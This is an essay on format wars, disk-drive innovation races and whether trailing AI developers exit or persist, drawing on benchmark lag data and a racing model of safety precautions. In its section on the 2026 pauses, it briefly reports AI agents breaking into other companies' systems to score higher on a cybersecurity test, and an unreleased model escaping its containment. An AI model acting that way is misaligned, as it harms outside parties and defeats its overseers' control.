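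When Toshiba dropped HD DVD, most of the market was still open. Anime News Network's *Toshiba Discontinues HD DVD Business* (2008) reports that combined sales of the two new formats were still only a single-digit percentage of standard DVD sales. On the day it withdrew, Toshiba had "no plans" to make Blu-ray products, according to Engadget's *Official* (2008), but it stayed in the market by switching to its rival's format. In 2009 it applied to join the Blu-ray companies' association and began selling Blu-ray players.

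Sony took far longer to abandon its own losing format. Its Betamax video recorder, introduced in 1975, lost to JVC's VHS during the 1980s. Sony started selling VHS recorders in 1988 but kept making Betamax recorders until 2002 and tapes until 2016. Owners kept buying tapes, and Sony had already paid for its factories, so each further year probably cost it little. Dating Sony's defeat from the end of production would therefore place it more than a decade too late.

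### When the losing side could have known

Economists have measured network effects most directly in an earlier format contest, between DVD and DIVX. The first DVD players reached American shops in early 1997. That September Circuit City, then the country's leading electronics retailer, announced DIVX, a DVD variant for people who preferred to rent. A DIVX disc cost $4 to $5 and played for 48 hours, after which the owner could pay to unlock it again. DIVX players could play ordinary DVDs, but DVD players couldn't play DIVX discs. Circuit City launched DIVX nationally a year after announcing it and ended it in June 1999.

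Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, estimated how monthly sales of DVD players to retailers from April 1997 to June 2000 changed with price, the season, studio support and the share of the 100 most successful films available on DVD. They estimated that each additional percentage point in that share raised player sales by about 5% (t-statistic of 3). Studios also release more films when more people own players, so Dranove and Gandal tried to isolate the effect of films on sales by using the numbers of video recorders, CD players and camcorders that people already owned. They concede that this is an imperfect fix.

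They also estimate that the DIVX announcement cut DVD player sales by about 20% in the last four months of 1997, presumably because some shoppers waited to see which format would win. People discussing the purchase online mentioned Betamax. The t-statistic is only −1.5, so the drop could be chance, but weekly sales also fell throughout the fourth quarter of 1997, when Christmas should have raised them, and rose strongly in the same quarter a year later.

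The end of DIVX in June 1999 had no detectable effect on DVD sales, which suggests that buyers had stopped taking DIVX seriously well before Circuit City gave up. How much earlier Circuit City could have known that DIVX would fail depends mostly on the studios' support for each format. The table gives the date on which each major studio committed to each format, and its share of the studios' combined takings from the 100 most successful films.

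| Studio | Share of takings | Committed to DVD | Committed to DIVX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 8% | Before launch | Never |
| Columbia | 7% | Before launch | Never |
| MGM/UA | 10% | Before launch | March 1998 |
| Universal | 15% | July 1997 | September 1997 |
| Disney | 18% | August 1997 | September 1997 |
| Paramount | 21% | April 1998 | September 1997 |
| 20th Century Fox | 21% | August 1998 | February 1998 |

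Dranove and Gandal treat January 1998 as the turning point. Circuit City demonstrated a DIVX prototype that month, but it had signed up only one other major retailer, and its only manufacturer, Zenith, was close to bankruptcy. Circuit City's shares had fallen 24% by then, while those of its rival Best Buy, which backed DVD, had risen 89%. Circuit City's used-car business was also struggling, so DIVX can't account for the whole fall.

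The table suggests that the outcome was still uncertain in January. Paramount and Fox, which together had 42% of the takings, hadn't yet committed to DVD, and Fox and MGM signed up for DIVX in the next two months. That spring, a manager could still reasonably have hoped that DIVX would succeed. By August, every major studio supported DVD and none had promised films to DIVX alone. Circuit City went ahead and launched DIVX nationally in September. By February 1999 it had invested more than $207 million, nearly 7% of its total assets. When it abandoned DIVX, there were at most 165,000 DIVX players in circulation, compared with at least 1.9 million DVD players, and fewer than 100 films were available only on DIVX.

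Circuit City may have hurt DIVX by letting its players play DVDs. This reassured buyers that their machine would still be useful if DIVX failed. But a studio could reach owners of both kinds of player by releasing a film on DVD, so it had little reason to make a DIVX disc. Dranove and Gandal think that launching late and failing to appeal to enthusiasts did at least as much damage.

### Why followers tried harder in disk drives

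Disk-drive makers competed to store more data in the same space, and customers would switch to whichever company had the densest drive. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) used storage density to measure who was ahead during the 1970s and 1980s. He found that the companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, after controlling for technological opportunity, access to financing, and which firms entered and left. The pattern was weaker when companies made drives for their own computers, perhaps because those drives didn't have to compete for customers.

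*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual explanation, which goes back to a 1983 model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year from the best drive on sale and a follower earns 10. A better drive would earn its inventor 120 and leave everyone else with 10. The follower gains 110 by inventing it, but the leader gains only 20 if nobody else was about to, because most of its new sales replace its own old ones. If a rival would certainly have invented the drive otherwise, the leader's income would have fallen to 10, so it gains 110 too. Leaders are rarely that certain, so they usually have less to gain than followers do.

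Igami estimated the size of this effect, which economists call cannibalization, with data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established companies had lower costs than newcomers and good reason to innovate before them, but they innovated later. In a draft of the study, cannibalization explains at least 51% of the delay.

According to Franco and Filson's *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (2000), Lerner's evidence shows that companies close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. This is milder than epsilon-preemption, in which any follower quits at once, but the companies that left probably did so for the reason Fudenberg and colleagues give, that they had no realistic hope of getting ahead.

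Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues, in *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, repeated the analysis for disk-drive makers worldwide from 1965 to 1998. They also found that the leaders in one year were less likely to innovate in the next than the firms right behind them. But laggards survived longer than expected in a winner-take-all race, and strategic explanations didn't account for this well. The data fit a process in which each company's technology improves by a partly random percentage, which favors the leaders only on average.

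Some of the followers' extra innovation may therefore have little to do with incentives. A company usually takes the lead by launching a new drive, and its next one won't be ready for a while. Its rivals are partway through their own projects, so one of them is likely to launch next even if every company, including the leader, is trying equally hard.

Evidence from other computer hardware is mixed. *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* (Khanna, 1995) found signs of racing among mainframe companies at the technical frontier. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) cites Khanna and Lerner as evidence that lagging firms try to catch up, which earlier models had trouble explaining. In Doraszelski's model, a firm's chance of success depends on what it has already learned and what it spends now, and under some conditions the follower works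 harder than the leader.

*An empirical study of technological leadership and persistence in product innovation* (Fontana, Moriniello and Vezzulli, 2013), a conference draft, found the opposite in office network equipment. Among 265 firms that launched 1,818 products between 1990 and 1999, those closest to the technical frontier were the most likely to launch another product in the next period. The studies used different measures, however, and a leader can launch many products without improving on its best one. The markets also differed. In network equipment, a few companies dominated the most advanced routers, and newcomers could enter only at the cheap end of the market.

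### A new prize with each generation

Disk-drive makers could recover after losing to a rival because each new generation of drives gave them another chance to compete. The mainframe drives of the 1970s used 14-inch disks. Smaller disks followed for minicomputers, desktop computers and laptops, and each size attracted customers that the previous leaders didn't have. New companies led four of the six product generations introduced by 1990.

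Firms had the best chance of overtaking the leaders while a generation was young. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a model of a race with several generations on data from 1977 to 1997. Small firms sold their own products when they pioneered a generation or improved a young one. Once a generation had matured, they licensed their inventions to others and the leaders stayed ahead.

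Newcomers could often start near the technological frontier because their founders had worked for a leading firm. Franco and Filson found that companies started by former employees of existing drive makers were the most important type of entrant between 1977 and 1997, and that technically advanced firms produced more of them. Shugart had seven such descendants. Six were still operating in 1991, including the four largest American suppliers of drives to computer makers. This learning effect is stronger than the one Choi describes, because the founders brought knowledge of how to build the product as well as confidence that it could work.

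The continuation rule can show what the next generation is worth to a company that has just lost. Suppose a firm has an even chance of finishing its product and a remaining cost of 10. If a standard has tipped against it, its remaining prize might be 2. Its expected prize is then 1, which is less than the remaining cost, so it should stop.

Now suppose the firm makes disk drives. Continuing with its current drive would cost 10, but its rival's success has cut the remaining prize to 10, so it expects only 5 from finishing. The next generation offers a prize of 60, and the firm would have a one-in-four chance of winning it at a cost of 8, an expected gain of 7. If the firm can keep its engineers and customers for that contest only by continuing with the current drive, even if the drive ultimately fails, then continuing is worth 12 and the firm should do it. If it could enter the next generation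 anyway, as many start-ups did, it should drop the current drive and start on the next one. Researchers would then see a termination by a company that was still in the race.

Patents fall between the two cases, because a patent shuts the loser out of one invention but leaves other ways to reach the same result. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes a study of companies that applied for patents on the same invention without knowing about each other. The losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, and those that continued had to find a technical approach the winner's patent didn't cover.

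Disk drives were a risky business, even though firms got repeated chances. Of the 138 companies known to have entered by 1990, 103 had failed and competitors had absorbed six more. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* (2026) counts more than 220 manufacturers since 1956 and three today, Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. According to Franco and Filson, profits were low while the industry was expanding and rose only as it matured, so many companies that kept going probably never earned back what they spent.

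## Whether trailing AI developers exit or persist

A disk-drive maker that lost in one generation of drives could compete in the next, and AI developers get new chances even more often. Epoch AI, a research organization, ranks language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on an index that combines more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

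These figures make the race look more open than it is, because Epoch counts models, not companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but one of those changes was from OpenAI's o1-mini to OpenAI's o1. Judging by the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI was in first place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Epoch also counts any model with a higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

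### How far behind the followers are

The table shows how late some of the trailing AI developers were by listing, for each model, an earlier one with a higher score from Epoch. The highest score at the end of April 2026 was 161.3, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Developer and model | Released | Score | Earlier model that scored higher | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 |
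| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 |

Gap estimates for individual models are rough. Epoch's plausible range for Grok 4.3 Beta is 146 to 155, and those nine points are about as much as the leaders gained between the spring and the end of 2025.

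Epoch AI has measured the lag more carefully for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than that earlier model. An earlier Epoch study estimated the lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

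Epoch acknowledges that the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their most capable models. The estimated gap also depends on the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a model released only 3.4 months earlier on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for following furniture assembly from photographs.

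### What a leader's success teaches its followers

When one developer succeeds, its rivals learn that the goal can be reached. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model, although it hadn't fully caught up. According to the same analysis, it had taken more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4.

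DeepSeek probably didn't start from nothing when o1-preview came out in September 2024. It had published the training technique behind R1 that February, in work on mathematics. As with most second drugs in a class, the follower was already well into development when the leader succeeded. The four months DeepSeek took to finish after o1-preview therefore don't show how long copying takes from the beginning.

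A model can also match a leader's test results well before customers find it as useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this has changed with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

Trailing developers sometimes learn a rival's method as well as the fact that it works. DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. A drug company has to publish its invention to patent it, but the patent then stops others from selling it. Nothing comparable stopped DeepSeek's rivals from using its method.

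A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University did this for less than $600, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable imitation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had found signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. Distillation works best for catching up, because it gives the follower few abilities that the stronger model lacks. The stronger model's developer can also make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts.

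For these reasons, matching an older model takes much less computation than building the first one. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, and that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh as many, to train V4 Pro. V4 Pro came out about nine months after GPT-5 and scored almost the same. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes failed experiments. Using more computation doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is about fifty times the figure for V4 Pro, and Grok 4 scored 147.

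In terms of the continuation rule, a rival's success raises a follower's chance of matching that rival and lowers the follower's remaining cost, but it does the same for every other follower. Once several companies can match last year's best model, and some give theirs away, customers won't pay much for another.

### Developers that stopped

At least six well-known developers have left the race to train large general-purpose models, or have mostly left it.

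| Developer | What changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | In March 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff | Inflection turned to business customers |
| Adept (US) | In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its staff | A smaller team kept working on software agents |
| Character.AI (US) | In August 2024 Google hired back its founders | The chatbot service, with more use of other companies' models |
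| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | In September 2024 it stopped competing to build ever-larger models | Specialized models, and a platform that can run other companies' models |
| 01.AI (China) | Around the end of 2024 it stopped training its largest models | Business services, later built on DeepSeek's models |
| Baichuan (China) | In 2025 it narrowed its work to medicine | Medical models |

Less than two weeks before Microsoft hired its leaders, Inflection released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, so it didn't stop because its technology had failed. Its leaders continued developing AI at Microsoft. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* reports that Microsoft AI, under what Langford calls its "ex-Inflection leadership", unveiled seven models of its own in 2026 and plans a laboratory for superintelligence. Langford, who led another research group at Microsoft, left after complaining that the division's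 philosophy was "scaling, and aggressively not research". A study would count Inflection as an exit if it tracked companies, but as a move to a richer owner if it tracked teams.

Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have required a great deal of attention to fundraising. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, likewise argued that only the largest technology companies could afford to keep training the biggest models, and he moved part of his team to a joint laboratory with Alibaba.

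Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, but not in response to stronger rivals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators in its court filing, not a competitor's model. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the service. The company had also lost its best researchers two years earlier. Forristal, in *The AI graveyard*, reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license its technology and bring back its founders.

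A privacy-focused assistant called Ollie closed soon afterwards and did blame competition. "We got close, but ultimately couldn't keep up," its co-founder wrote in a statement that Forristal quotes. Companies rarely announce such a clear case of discouragement, but Ollie was a consumer product, and its maker was not at the technical frontier.

Aleph Alpha is the clearest case of discouragement among the six. In late 2023 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, part of which was research and business commitments. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. By then GPT-4 had several competitors, and Meta was giving away a model that matched it.

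Even so, Aleph Alpha quit only part of the race. One of its chief executives said in ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose* that it had spent the past year focusing on specialized language models for governments and regulated industries. StartupCafe's *Un laborator AI canadian cumpără un startup german* reports that the company also joined a consortium of 20 European organizations to develop open models. In April 2026 it agreed to be taken over by Cohere, a Canadian developer that is also trailing but still trains its own models.

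These companies mostly stopped between generations of models. None is known to have abandoned a nearly finished model because a rival had released a better one. They decided that they couldn't pay for the next, larger model or couldn't earn back its cost.

### Developers that stayed

Meta had the most public setback when its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. It could have switched to building its products on another company's model, but it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory, and released Muse Spark a year after Llama 4. Muse Spark was about four months behind the leaders, the smallest gap in the table above.

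xAI persisted too, but slipped further back. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3. Grok 4.3 Beta scored only two points more nine months later, while the leading score had risen by more than eleven points since GPT-5's release that August. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which gives it a richer owner.

France's Mistral still trains its own models, and investors valued it at nearly €12 billion in September 2025. DeepSeek, which belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, has released several larger models since R1. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, published its first language model, MiMo, in April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT showed that such models could attract a mass market. Xiaomi may have started because a rival had succeeded, as the continuation rule predicts some companies will.

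These lists are short and have no control group. We can't know whether Inflection would have continued if GPT-4 had failed. The lists also include only companies famous enough for journalists to notice. A laboratory that stops training models and starts renting a rival's may never announce it, and one that keeps releasing small models might be counted as persisting long after it has given up on competing, like Krieger's zombies.

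The timing doesn't help much either. Four of the six changes came within about seven months of each other in 2024. Any of several things could explain that, including the arrival of more competitors at GPT-4's level, the rising price of the next generation of models, and large companies' demand for experienced staff. Because all four developers faced these conditions at once, their changes shouldn't be treated as four separate reactions to a rival.

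The lists suggest that access to money distinguishes the developers that stayed from those that stopped better than distance from the leader does. Inflection's model was close to GPT-4 when its team left, while xAI was at least eight months behind the leader in April 2026 and kept going. Of the developers that stayed, Meta, xAI and Xiaomi have a large business behind them. Most of those that stopped were start-ups that depended on raising new funds, like the small drug companies that couldn't finance their next trial.

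### How the decision differs from a drug company's

| | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| When the rival succeeds | On a known approval date, usually after published trials | On the day of release, with no approval decision |
| Legal protection | Patents bar others from selling the same molecule | Patents matter little; developers rely on secrecy |
| Next opportunity | A new drug takes many years | New models arrive every few months |
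| Remaining cost | Falls as a project advances | Starts again, usually higher, with each generation |
| Outside money | Investors, partners, sometimes governments | Parent companies, investors, governments |
| Partial exit | Sell or license the drug | Stop training and build on somebody else's model |

AI has no equivalent of a drug approval date, which makes the effect of a rival's success harder to measure. Kao and Rao could compare firms before and after an FDA decision that the firms didn't control. An AI company chooses its own release date, often knowing what its rivals are about to launch, so a researcher would have trouble telling a reaction to a rival's release from a coincidence. The 17 leading models in Epoch's data came out so close together that most months include news from some rival.

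An AI developer's remaining cost resets with every generation, because it has to start again, and this probably matters more for its decision to exit or persist. In Rao's data, a rival's approval mainly deterred companies that hadn't yet started Phase III. An AI developer can finish a training run within months, so it has few occasions to abandon one halfway. This fits with the six developers having stopped between generations.

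Suppose a trailing developer has a one-in-five chance of success in each generation. The first generation offers a prize of 60 and costs 8, so the expected prize is 12 and the developer enters. If the prize doubles and the cost triples with each generation, the second has an expected prize of 24 and costs 24, so the developer breaks even. The third has an expected prize of 48 and costs 72, so the developer should stop, even though nothing has happened to its rivals or its technology. It would break even again if a parent company or a government paid a third of the third generation's cost.

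Some governments do support trailing developers. The Cohere deal values the combined company at about $20 billion, compared with just under $7 billion for Cohere alone in 2025. Germany plans to be an anchor customer and to favor "sovereign" AI, meaning systems over which customers keep control, in public purchasing. The Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, is investing $600 million and providing the data centers. These buyers want independence from American companies, which OpenAI can't offer by making a better model. Domestic vaccine developers in China and Iran had similar protection. For an AI developer, that protection would last only as long as the government was willing to use a model weaker than the best available.

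Building on another company's model has no close equivalent in drug development. A developer such as 01.AI can stop training its own models, the most expensive part of its work, and keep its customers, much as Toshiba stayed in the market for disc players by adopting Blu-ray. Open-weight models make the switch cheap, because the developer can run and adjust them itself. DeepSeek's success may have done more to end other companies' training than OpenAI's did, because a start-up gains little by spending heavily on a model that is slightly worse than a free one.

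Such exits would appear in a count of companies training the largest models but not in a count of companies selling AI services. Counting model trainers, however, would also make the developers look as though they had failed, when some of them had only started buying models instead of making their own.

### The pauses of 2026 were not reactions to rivals

Several of the slowdowns in 2026 happened at the leading companies, and for reasons that have little to do with falling behind.

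In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it.

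On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

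Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. But *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and concludes that the company did postpone something.

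A dataset of slowdowns would need to leave out both cases or code them separately, because in each a company near the front postponed work that it intended to resume. A trailing developer that slows down because the prize has shrunk usually doesn't announce it and may never resume.

The pauses show how rivals affect a leader's decision to stop for safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The median model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index for slightly longer than six weeks. But a six-week pause would still leave Anthropic well ahead of developers that are half a year behind.

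### Whether the field will narrow

Trailing AI developers may persist because they can catch up quickly. If a model leads for only seven weeks and open-weight models match its abilities in four to six months, a leader cannot shut out rivals as a patent holder can. Followers spend less to reach the same result, and each new generation of models gives them another chance to lead. Governments and parent companies can also keep funding a developer long after ordinary investors would have stopped.

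People who expect trailing developers to drop out can point to the record by company. The leading model keeps changing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held nearly every first place in Epoch's table since early 2024, and only well-funded companies have stayed close to them. If the cost of each generation of models grows faster than the prize, fewer developers will be able to pay for the next one, even if followers never fall further behind technically.

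AI might also begin to speed up its own development. Lotz describes the concern about recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Leaders would then have a tool that followers lacked, especially if they kept their best models for internal use. The gap might grow with each generation, as in economic models where experience makes a firm more productive. Epoch's estimates of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but that change is far too small to show that this has begun.

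Neither exit nor persistence is clearly safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of developers that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The leader's level of precaution, *s*, is also the probability that its success doesn't end in disaster. Its lead in capability, *L*, is measured on the same scale, so a follower can make up a gap of 0.1 by cutting its precautions by 0.1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds the rival winning.

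To overtake the leader, the follower must cut its own precautions to just below *s* − *L*, which gives it that chance of a safe win. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *L*, which works out as

*s* ≤ *L* / *e*

If *e* is 0.5, a developer with a lead of 0.4 can keep its precautions at 80% without tempting the follower to overtake it. With a lead of 0.1, it can keep them at only 20%, and with a lead of 0.5 or more, it can take every precaution.

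In this version of the model, where both sides know how far apart they are, only the nearest rival matters. A developer that is far behind puts no pressure on the leader, so its exit makes no difference. Merging the trailing developers could even make things worse if it created one strong second-placed company. Two developers in a close race would cut more corners than a leader with ten distant followers. Having more developers is dangerous mainly because it makes a close rival more likely.

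The model assumes a single final prize and leaves out customers, regulators and reputation. A company that sells a new AI model every few months can lose business if one does harm, and may gain some by looking careful. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that news of its delay spread, but techtrenches.dev notes that index funds were buying the stock the same day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. In its listing documents, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

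Axios describes the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. The best safety argument for consolidation is that an agreement to slow down would be easier to negotiate and monitor among fewer developers. But a few companies would then control the technology, with fewer competitors to check their claims or offer customers an alternative.

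Distant followers that persist create a different risk, which the model leaves out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If such models match the leaders' cyber capabilities after six to seven months, as Epoch estimates, a leader's restrictions on dangerous uses give others about that long to prepare their defenses. Pausing training doesn't lengthen that period for models the leader has already released, because followers are working to match those. It only delays the next capabilities they will try to copy.
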